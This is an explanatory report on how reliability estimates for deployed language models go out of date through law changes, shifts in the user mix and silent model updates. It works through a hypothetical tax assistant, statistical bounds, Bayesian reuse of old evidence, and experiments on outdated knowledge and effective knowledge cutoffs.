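# How long reliability estimates for deployed language models stay valid

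## What a reliability estimate is and how it goes out of date

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and advice services on such models. Before release, they usually test the finished product on a set of questions and report the share it answered correctly. That figure is a reliability estimate, which is a measured rate of correct or acceptable behavior, with its uncertainty, for a stated system under stated conditions of use. Buyers, regulators and the companies themselves often keep using the estimate for months or years.

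A hypothetical firm builds an assistant that answers questions from US taxpayers. In June 2025 the firm tests the assistant on 1,000 questions, accountants grade the answers, and 950 are right. The firm releases the assistant on July 1 and advertises 95% accuracy.

Even on the day of the test, the 95% is meaningful only if we know what counts as a correct answer. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on calculating 51 made-up tax returns. For the same output, the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of returns exactly right, 52% right if every line could be off by up to $5, and 81% of individual lines right. For the assistant, we'll assume an answer is correct if an accountant would accept all of it.

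With the rule settled, the rate at time t depends on three things:

R(t) = Σₓ pₜ(x) · Pr[ Sₜ(x) ∈ Aₜ(x) ]

Here x is a request, and pₜ(x) is the share of requests at time t that are x. Together, these shares are the input distribution. Sₜ(x) is the deployed system's answer, and Aₜ(x) is the set of answers acceptable given the facts at that time. The formula uses a probability because the same system can answer the same request differently on two tries. The sum is an average over requests, weighted by how common each one is.

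The firm measured R once, using the system and the law as they were in June and its own guess at the requests. Anyone who quotes the 95% the following March assumes that none of the three has changed, or that the changes happen to cancel out.

### A new law and a new group of users

On July 4, 2025, three days after the release, the One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act became law and took effect for that same year, according to *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions* from the IRS, the US tax agency. The act raised the standard deduction, which is the amount filers may subtract from their income without listing expenses. It rose from $15,000 to $15,750 for single filers, Columbia Gorge News reported, and from $30,000 to $31,500 for married couples, according to Axios' *IRS releases new tax brackets, increases tax deductions* (2025). The act also created new deductions, including one of up to $6,000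 for people aged 65 and over. Some of the changes apply from the start of 2025, according to the IRS's *Taxpayers could see a change in their 2025 tax bill or refund* (2026).

On July 3, an assistant that told a single filer the 2025 standard deduction was $15,000 was correct. On July 5 the same answer was wrong, although the assistant had not changed. Suppose that 12% of requests depend on a provision that the act changed, and that the assistant used to answer 95% of those correctly, as it did with the rest. If it now gets all of them wrong, its overall accuracy falls to 0.88 × 95%, or 83.6%. Accuracy can't fall by more than 12 percentage points, because the act affects only 12% of requests. Statistical theory gives more general bounds of this kind.

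*WVU expert details important considerations for taxpayers using AI for tax preparation* (West Virginia University, 2026) gives an example of this kind of stale answer. Lauren Cooper, an accounting professor, asked ChatGPT whether tips are taxable. It replied that policymakers had only proposed relief and that tips remained taxable in the 2026 filing season, but the act had created a deduction for certain tips. This is one question to one unnamed version of ChatGPT, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

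A new law can also make the task itself harder. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn tax forms and their official instructions into computer programs in a single pass, then ran the programs on test returns. Claude Opus 5.5's programs got 92.2% of returns right for tax year 2024 and 52.5% for 2025. GPT-6's programs dropped from 100% to 95%. The models had each year's instructions, so outdated knowledge is not the obvious cause. However, the percentages are consistent with test sets of different sizes, and some of the gap between years may come from which returns were tested.

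The estimate can also go out of date when the law stays the same but the mix of users changes. Suppose that in June 90% of requests came from employees with one job, and the assistant got 97% of their questions right. The other 10% came from self-employed people, and it got 77% of theirs right, so the average was 95%. Over the winter the firm advertises to self-employed people, and their share of requests grows to 40%. The average drops to 89%, even though the assistant is as accurate as before for each group.

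Groups of users do change this fast. About 26% of Americans were using AI for their 2025 tax returns, up from 11% a year earlier, according to an Adobe poll reported in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* Even if all the earlier users came back, more than half the group would be new. The poll does not show whether the newcomers have harder tax questions. If they do, average accuracy will fall. In her own study, Cooper found ChatGPT less accurate on complex cases, on questions that require weighing a person's circumstances, and on recent changes in the law.

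Researchers who study data streams call a shift in the mix of inputs "virtual drift" and a shift in which output is right for a given input "real drift". *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that virtual drift can be detected from the inputs alone, while detecting real drift typically takes fresh, correctly labeled examples. The firm can count freelancers in its logs, but somebody who knows the law has to grade answers again to detect the effect of the new law. Drift also varies in speed. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) separates abrupt drift, such as a statute that takes effect on a given day, from incremental drift, such as a customer base that shifts over a winter.

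These definitions cover the data but not the system. In classical machine learning, the system was often a single model that its owner had trained and kept. A firm that rents its model from a provider also has to account for the system.

### How a model reaches the user

A developer collects a large body of text and adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts that text well. The developer then trains the model on example conversations and graded answers so that it follows instructions. Finally, the developer freezes the weights and releases the model, which does not learn from later news. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, its training data contains nothing. A model with a January 2025 cutoff has no information about a law from July 2025. This is why Bock and colleagues tested only models with a 2025 cutoff on taxes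 for 2024. Only testing can establish a model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it is in fact current on a given source.

Most firms don't have the model's weights. They send requests to a provider, and each request names a model. The name may identify a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that performance and behavior stay consistent. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, the alias "gpt-5.6" sent requests to "gpt-5.6-sol", according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user matches the short name "gpt-5" to the snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which is due to shut down on December 11, 2026.

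Requesting the snapshot by name is called version pinning. The snapshot is only one part of the system that answers the user, so finding out how much pinning keeps fixed requires auditing providers' documents. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release by the layer in which they occur. The right-hand column applies this scheme to the tax assistant.

| Layer | What can change there | Example in the tax assistant |
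|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, through more training or through rounding them to fewer digits (quantization) | The provider rounds the weights to save computing costs |
| System | System prompt, safety filters, search and other tools, routing between models, the amount of computation per answer | The firm switches off web search |
| Surface | Differences between the chat app and the programming interface, or a swap of models in mid-conversation | The phone app runs on another version than the website |

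The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. Suppose customers complain about long exchanges, so in October an engineer adds a line telling the assistant to answer at once, without follow-up questions. A fifth of requests leave out something that matters, such as marital status or state of residence. The assistant used to ask for the missing detail and got 90% of these requests right, but now it guesses and gets 50% right. The overall rate drops by eight points to 87%, even though the law, the users and the model's weights are the same as in June. If the firm does not publicly tie the change to a named version and a date, it counts as a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition.

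A model's behavior can change while its weights stay fixed, because its output also depends on all the text it receives, including the system prompt, any web pages a search tool has fetched, and the conversation so far. Behavior can also depend on other software that chooses which model gets the request or acts on the output.

Han and colleagues had models work out 2025 returns directly, with and without web search. GPT-6 got 38% entirely right without search and 66% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 40% to 64%, and Claude Fable 5.1 only from 40% to 48%. The gain from a single tool thus ranged from 8 to 28 points depending on the model, so the firm cannot use a correction factor from somebody else's test. The amount of computation per answer matters too. Bock and colleagues ran each model at five settings and found that the Claude models of 2025 improved greatly with more computation, while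 Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped gaining beyond a certain point.

Providers also change models without changing their names. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI announced such an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and its API.

### Drift, chance and a test that never fitted

A score of 94% on a second test doesn't necessarily mean that anything has changed. With 950 right answers out of 1,000, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. The difference between two such tests, each with its own sample of questions, has a margin of error of about two points either way. The drop to 83.6% after the new law would be far outside that margin. But if the firm had used 100 questions each time, the margin would be over seven points, and the firm could mistake the fall from 95% to 89% that the freelancers caused for chance variation.

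Chance affects a reliability estimate through both the choice of questions and the model's answers. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The tax firm needs the second figure, which has a wider interval because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Answers to the same question can also vary. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent when given the same question repeatedly on one task, but less so on the other.

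Average accuracy doesn't show whether an assistant fails at random or always on the same questions. Suppose it has a 95% chance of answering any question correctly, independently each time. A customer who asks the same question four times then gets four right answers only 81% of the time. If the assistant instead always gets the same 95% of questions right, the customer gets four right answers 95% of the time. For reasons like this, Princeton University researchers commenting on a draft NIST guide to AI testing called accuracy necessary but insufficient and measured twelve aspects of reliability.

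A larger sample does not fix a test that asked the wrong questions. *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, by Woock for the personal-finance site NerdWallet, describes a trial in which three testers put seven questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity. Three questions came from an IRS practice quiz for tax preparers, and the chatbots got almost all of these right. For the other four, the testers played invented filers who did not give every fact up front. In these conversations, chatbots told people to file in the wrong state, sometimes assumed a single return without mentioning any alternative, and treated overtime pay as not deductible when it was. The trial's 63 transcripts are too few to yield an error rate. The trial also mixes errors with different causes, since the overtime error may come from outdated law, while a mistake about where someone lives has nothing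 to do with the date.

If the tax firm based its 1,000 questions on exam papers, the 95% estimate may already have been wrong on July 1, with a true rate of 80%. *TaxCalcBench* is also narrower than real filing, because its cases are fairly simple federal returns and the model receives every input correct and complete. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write more generally in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST, that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for what happens in real use.

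Repeating the test helps only as far as the firm updates it. Reusing the old questions and answer key can reveal a change in the system but little else, and would even count an improved assistant's answer of $15,750 as wrong. The firm needs a corrected key to account for the new law and a fresh sample of real requests to account for the freelancers. Not every operator has such data. The IRS runs its own chatbots, and *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general found the performance data so unreliable that the agency can hardly tell whether the chatbots work.

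Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, use the term "temporal validity" for evidence that still applies at the time of a decision. They illustrate its loss with a smooth curve, Conf₀ · e^(−λ(t − t₀)), in which confidence shrinks at a rate λ that differs from field to field, but they add that real decay often comes in jumps. It did for the tax assistant, where a label reading "valid for six months" would have failed on the third day after release. Other changes are scheduled, such as the further rise in the standard deduction for single filers, to $16,100, for tax year 2026. Rao and colleagues list the right interval between checks among the field's open questions. The firm, and anyone else who holds a figure like its 95%, need to work out how long and under what conditions they can rely on it.

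## What statistical theory allows after conditions change

An accuracy of 95% allows many harmless slips, but the tax firm may want a stricter claim about serious errors, such as answers that would cost a customer a penalty. Suppose the firm's accountants find no serious errors in the assistant's answers to 3,000 test requests. The true rate could still be above zero, because a sample of that size can easily contain no example of a rare failure. Statistical theory gives an upper limit for the rate and shows what happens to that limit when the requests or the system change.

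### The rule of three

Let p be the true failure rate. One random request then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. Statisticians call this calculation, 3 divided by the number of tests, the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. By this rule, the complication rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 operations without a complication.

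The usual formula for a confidence interval breaks down when there are no failures, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so the firm would need roughly 4,700 tests to support the same 0.1% claim.

The rule assumes that the system stays the same during the test and afterwards. An update under an unchanged name, like OpenAI's update to GPT-5.5 Instant, breaks this assumption. The rule also assumes that the test requests are random draws from the real input distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that both updates and changing surroundings can invalidate the common assumption of a constant failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini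 (1993) had already observed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another.

The draws must also be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons why software failures cluster. A first failure can corrupt the program's internal state, or the surroundings can produce a run of difficult inputs. Similarly, in a chat, a wrong guess about a customer's marital status may spoil every later answer. Suppose the firm's 3,000 answers came from 300 conversations of ten answers each. If the answers in a conversation always succeed or fail together, the firm has only 300 independent tests and a bound of 1%.

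### A small share of new requests

Now suppose that a share d of requests comes to be of a kind that the test did not cover, while the other requests keep their old mix. The failure rate on the old kinds is still at most p. The firm knows nothing about the new kind, so the cautious assumption is that the assistant fails on every such request. Littlewood and Strigini suggest the same treatment for doubtful modelling assumptions in general: assume a failure whenever the assumption does not hold. The worst-case failure rate is then

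(1 − d)p + d

With p = 0.1% and d = 2%, the worst case is about 2.1%, or 21 times the original bound. Almost all of that comes from the new requests, so further tests on the old kinds of request barely help. Even 30,000 tests without a failure, which would lower p to 0.01%, would only reduce the worst case to 2.01%.

A similar limit applies when no new kinds of request appear and only the proportions change. The failure rate can rise by at most the sum of the increases in share. When the self-employed share of the tax firm's customers grew by 30 percentage points, accuracy could have fallen by up to 30 points, but it fell by six.

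The worst case is often far too pessimistic, since language models can answer many questions that no tester thought of, but the firm needs evidence before it relies on that. If accountants grade 60 requests of the new kind and find no serious error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the serious error rate for that kind. The overall bound then drops from 2.1% to about 0.2%, although the combined confidence may be as low as 90% because two 95% bounds must both hold. When the new kind makes up 2% of requests, someone has to search about 3,000 requests to find 60 examples.

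The firm could rely on the old test and check only for new kinds of request, but this would save grading, not sampling. Suppose a reader can recognize new kinds of request on sight and finds none in a fresh sample of n. By the rule of three, new kinds could still make up 3/n of all requests. Limiting that share to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 fresh requests, as many as the original test used. The worst-case failure rate is then 0.2%, double the original bound. If the accountants instead graded those 3,000 requests and found no serious error, they would have a bound of 0.1% without needing the old test.

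Reading requests also wouldn't reveal a change like the new tax law, which altered the right answers but not the questions. At 500 requests a day, the firm needs six days to collect 3,000, and usage can shift again in that time.

### What old evidence is still worth

So far, the firm has either relied fully on its old test or, for new kinds of request, ignored it. Bayesian statistics offers a way to give the old test partial weight. An assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with test results. But when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and people can rarely justify a complete distribution.

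Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that he or she can defend, for example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000." Infinitely many priors fit that statement. Mathematicians work out which one gives the lowest confidence after the tests, and the assessor reports that figure.

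For clean tests, the least favorable prior is simple. Let ε be the target that the developers hoped to reach, θ the assessor's initial confidence that they reached it, and p the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The least favorable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n clean tests, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is

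θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

An assessor who starts out 80% confident (θ) that a system's failure probability is at most 0.01% (ε) needs about 1,730 tests without a failure to become 95% confident that it is at most 0.1% (p). If θ is only 10%, the number rises to about 5,700. The rule of three requires 3,000, but its 95% means that a system with a failure probability above 0.1% would pass all the tests less than about 5% of the time, whereas the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this particular system.

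In August 2026, researchers at the University of Warwick applied the method to a change of conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven through a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The car stays the same. Their example uses illustrative numbers instead of real driving records:

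- For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios.
- The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.
- The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, so the 1,000 old winter scenarios replace about 120 new summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates, and its maximum depends on the assessor's beliefs and the chosen failure rates.

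The exchange rate is only an illustration. The short paper omits the proof, and its starting value is slightly higher than the 82.7% that the formula above gives for 200 clean scenarios and the same beliefs. For a language model, the larger obstacle is justifying the belief that the new conditions are probably no worse. Weather records can support that belief for a car that moves from winter to summer, but after a new tax law, the firm has good reason to expect worse conditions.

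Zhao and colleagues' 2020 study covers changes to the system as well as to its surroundings. An assessor might want to be 95% confident that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 per 100 million miles in the US in 2013. A classical calculation, equivalent to the rule of three, requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million such miles.

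Now suppose the company replaces the car's software after those 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million new miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did, even though the assessor has more evidence than before. This is because the assessment of the old version began with a strong belief about that version itself, while for the new version the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

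A very good record for the old version can increase the number of miles its successor must drive. The more miles the old version drives without a death, the more likely it is that the old version was exceptionally safe and therefore hard for its successor to match. Under the least favorable prior, the remaining doubt is then about whether the successor is worse. For 80% confidence in the successor, the required number of new miles first falls as old miles accumulate, then rises without limit.

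Old records also need enough detail to distinguish one kind of error from another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. It finds that records which combine the two can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A log that marks the tax assistant's answers only as right or wrong has the same defect if the firm later needs to know which errors led to penalties.

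### The argument that drift rules out safety-critical use

Computer systems in civil airliners have to be far more reliable than a tax assistant. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. If an assessor starts with no prior beliefs about a system and watches it run for some time without failure, there is only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the assessor would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method existed to validate such levels of reliability for complex software.

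Their result holds even if nothing ever changes. People who worry about drift add further premises to reach a conclusion about general-purpose AI. Put in full, the argument runs:

1. An AI system in a safety-critical role must come with evidence that its rate of dangerous failures will stay very low for as long as it is in service.
2. Nobody can derive that rate from the inner workings of a large general-purpose model, so the evidence has to come from testing the model as a black box.
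3. Such tests support a failure rate only for the system that people tested and for inputs like those in the test.
4. In open-ended use, the inputs, the facts and the system change by amounts that nobody can limit in advance.
5. Neither old evidence nor new tests can restore the estimate fast enough.

It follows that nobody can show that a black-box general-purpose AI system meets safety-critical standards throughout its time in service.

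*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to making the whole argument. It says AI in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. It also points out that any evaluation by testing assumes that inputs in use resemble inputs in the test, which makes long-term guarantees difficult because inputs naturally shift. For example, a self-driving car may drive a million safe miles and then become less safe because human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it. The paper adds that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that inputs will shift. However, it calls guarantees based on testing "challenging" and does not claim they are impossible.

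The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the report's committee, is quoted in Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) as saying, "Machine learning systems tend to fail when they encounter novelty." Systems in an open world will encounter novelty, and the assumptions behind methods for detecting it cannot be checked before deployment. The committee also found that the size of models such as large language models had so far made it virtually impossible to explain their outputs or trace errors to their source.

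However, the committee focused on systems such as automated vehicles and surgical robots, not chatbots, and described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Its best-known comparison is between 97% accuracy in recognizing images and a permitted error rate of one in a billion. The gap is real, but mislabeling one image is not the same as a dangerous failure of a whole vehicle.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that current techniques can't reduce the failure rates of general-purpose AI to the level many high-stakes settings require. It also concludes that use across many sectors makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult. Neither finding depends on change over time, so the report supports the conclusion more than it supports the argument from drift.

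How much drift matters depends on the target failure rate. For a target of one in a billion, the rule of three requires three billion failure-free tests, which is infeasible even before drift adds to the difficulty. For a target of 0.1%, the required 3,000 tests are feasible, but the result can be invalidated if new kinds of requests make up 2% of the total. Assumptions about change therefore matter most for moderately strict targets, where testing would otherwise be enough.

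### Replies to the argument

Developers can challenge the fourth premise, that nobody can limit changes in advance, by restricting their reliability claims to a defined domain. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certificate for the maximum probability of failure within such a domain, without access to the model's inner workings. The certificate doesn't cover inputs outside the domain, so the operator needs a detector to flag them.

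In the tax example, a filter that caught and refused 95% of the new requests would cut their share from 2% to 0.1%, and the worst-case failure rate to 0.2%. But the firm can't test the filter on kinds of request that don't exist yet. The filter would also miss a new law, as would a person reading the requests. With the filter, the reliability claim no longer covers general-purpose use. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, told Frueh that safety engineers restrict the domain to achieve a certain level of safety, while machine learning researchers want a model that generalizes across all environments.

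*What's Really Different with AI?*, a 2025 paper on automated driving, makes a different objection to the fourth premise. It argues that conventional systems in open surroundings face the same uncertainty about inputs, so this uncertainty is no reason to single out AI. That is right about inputs, but engineers can inspect much of a conventional system's design, so the premise about black boxes still distinguishes AI from conventional systems.

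**Safety margins.** A developer can aim for a much lower failure rate than the application needs, so that some deterioration does no harm. This challenges the third premise, that a test supports a claim only under the tested conditions. Suppose the tax firm can tolerate serious errors in 1% of answers and has shown a rate of at most 0.1%. By the worst-case formula, up to about 0.9% of requests can then be of new kinds. Even a perfect score on the old kinds would raise this only to 1%, because a margin cannot cover a share of unknown requests larger than the tolerated failure rate.

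Safety margins work better for bridges than for software because builders know what puts a bridge under stress, and a slightly heavier load has a slightly larger effect. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has neither advantage, since specific and non-obvious combinations of events cause it to fail.

Engineers can also add a safety margin outside the software, with backup systems that limit the damage when the software fails. This challenges the first premise, that the AI itself must have a very low failure rate. British nuclear guidelines took this approach by the early 1990s. Plant designers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant had to provide the remaining protection. The National Academies committee similarly suggests radar or lidar as a backup when a camera-based system fails to recognize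 an object.

Backups work best when they fail independently. If two independent systems each fail once in 1,000 cases, both fail together once in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Drift can also make systems fail together. For example, two language models that learned the tax code before July 2025 would both give the old standard deduction.

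Conservative Bayesian inference weakens the fifth premise, that nobody can restore the estimate fast enough, by reusing some of the old evidence. The examples from Warwick and from Zhao and colleagues show that this evidence can reduce the number of new tests, but only modestly unless the assessor is nearly certain that the change did no harm. Developers can also limit each claim to a limited period ahead. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues on releasing self-driving cars in stages this way, so that safe operation in one stage supports a stronger claim for the next. This also weakens the first premise, because the developer no longer has to make a claim about the whole time in service at the start.

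**Newer models are usually better.** If so, an update should seldom make an old estimate too optimistic. This is an objection to the fourth premise for changes in the system, and it could provide the belief that partial reuse needs. It doesn't address new laws or new users, and a model that is better on average can still make a particular dangerous error more often. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, also objects that language models' benchmark scores have risen without matching improvements in real-world reliability and guarantees.

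Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted repair to conventional software can introduce a new fault, and that in some large systems repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They accept that a series of small changes can build trust if engineers understand how the parts interact. Replacing a language model with a newly trained one is rarely a small change of that kind.

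The word "usually" also has to be stated as a probability. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor who starts with no opinion about a process and then sees it succeed n times in a row should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten updates in a row that made nothing worse, that is about 92%. A provider would need 98 such updates in a row to reach 99%, the level at which Zhao and colleagues' example still required 19 million new miles.

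## Experiments on outdated knowledge and knowledge cutoffs

The worst-case bounds assume that a model fails on every request of a new kind. Experiments can measure how much accuracy models actually lose when the world changes after their training. The loss depends heavily on which questions the researchers ask and whether the model can search the web.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

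Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained a small language model on documents written up to September 2017. They then tested it on news and scientific abstracts from 2018 and 2019. Their measure was perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln Pr[wordᵢ | earlier words] )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely words.

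Some months contain longer documents, which raises perplexity for any model, so a rise over time doesn't by itself show that a model is out of date. The researchers therefore trained a second model on the same amount of text but included documents from 2018 and 2019, leaving out the test documents. They tested both models on the same documents and used the difference in perplexity to measure the effect of outdated training data.

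| Test text | Up-to-date model | Outdated model | Increase | Share of the up-to-date model's training text from 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT collection) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.34% | 6.3% |
| News (CustomNews collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.04% | 34.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.90% | 14.5% |

The gap between the outdated and up-to-date models widened over the two test years on all three collections. Its size also depended on how much recent text the up-to-date model had been trained on, so 16% is not a general rate of decline. The outdated model did worst on proper nouns and numbers, and its performance declined faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. An outdated model with 60% more parameters had lower perplexity, but its performance did not decline significantly more slowly. By late 2019, the smaller, up-to-date model outperformed this larger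 one.

Because perplexity doesn't measure how often a model answers incorrectly, Lazaridou and colleagues also asked 438 questions about who held various government posts in 2019. Models whose training text ended earlier were substantially less accurate. They then gave two models 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009, along with the articles. One model's training text ended in 2008 and the other's in 2009, but both scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The older model did no worse when it was given the article, which is why people expect search to fix outdated knowledge.

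Whether a model does worse on newer text can depend on the kind of text. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models predicted new Wikipedia text about as well as old text, but did worse on BBC news the newer it was. In a sample of these texts, GPT-4o classified about 98% of those from Wikipedia as being about historical matters and about 92% of those from the BBC as being about recent events.

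According to *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021), a model trained on both "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers", without dates, may end up with low confidence in either. The paper's model, trained on news from 2010 to 2018, scored 28.1 out of 100 on changing facts from those years and 19.8 on facts from 2019 and 2020. Labeling each training text with its year raised the scores to 29.6 and 22.2, but could not supply facts from after 2018.

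### Where a model's knowledge really ends

A developer's stated cutoff is a single date, but a model may have been trained on several versions of the same document. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) worked out which version a model's knowledge matches best. They collected copies of 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they computed the model's perplexity on the openings of the articles, discarded the most extreme values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

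For three models trained on the Pile, a public text collection, the method estimated an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama, another open model, was trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Most came from web crawls, which are automated copies of large parts of the web. A 2023 crawl still picks up old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles that other websites made years earlier. Software for removing duplicates often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so old versions can appear many times, while the official recent copy typically appears once.

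The Pile's developers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When other developers removed those repeats and retrained a model, its effective cutoff moved earlier. News articles in the study did not have this problem. A newspaper story usually has one version, and perplexity on *New York Times* articles rose at the date the training data ended, as expected.

Tax rules are more like Wikipedia articles, because old versions stay online after new ones replace them. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a person who asks for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is in 2023 but whose effective cutoff for the tax code is in 2022. Similarly, a model with a stated cutoff in August 2025 might still give $15,000 as the standard deduction when the tax firm's customers ask, because years of web pages list the older amounts.

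This method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which providers of closed models often do not reveal. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked each model 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average grade fell abruptly.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Dates of abrupt falls |
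|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its own cutoff is a poor test. The cutoff date stated by the developer was right for some models but ten months too late for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then up to December 2024, and 0.05 for later events.

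Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two falls may reflect separate phases of training. But eleven models from nine companies show a fall in the same eight days, February 19 to 26, 2023, and it is unlikely that so many companies ended a training phase in the same week. Perhaps the later questions are harder, or the web's coverage of events changed around then. The falls near the end of each model's knowledge are larger and do not coincide in this way.

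A detected cutoff can reflect training to refuse as well as missing knowledge, because developers train models to decline questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions about events after December 2024. For users, a refusal is better than a wrong answer. The model gpt-oss-120b refused only 32% of questions about events after its detected cutoff, and it answered most of the others badly.

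Models can also know about events after their stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the cutoff date may cover only the first stage of training, while the user ratings collected for later stages leak some newer information. A system prompt can also supply newer information. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly named the president inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was in November 2024.

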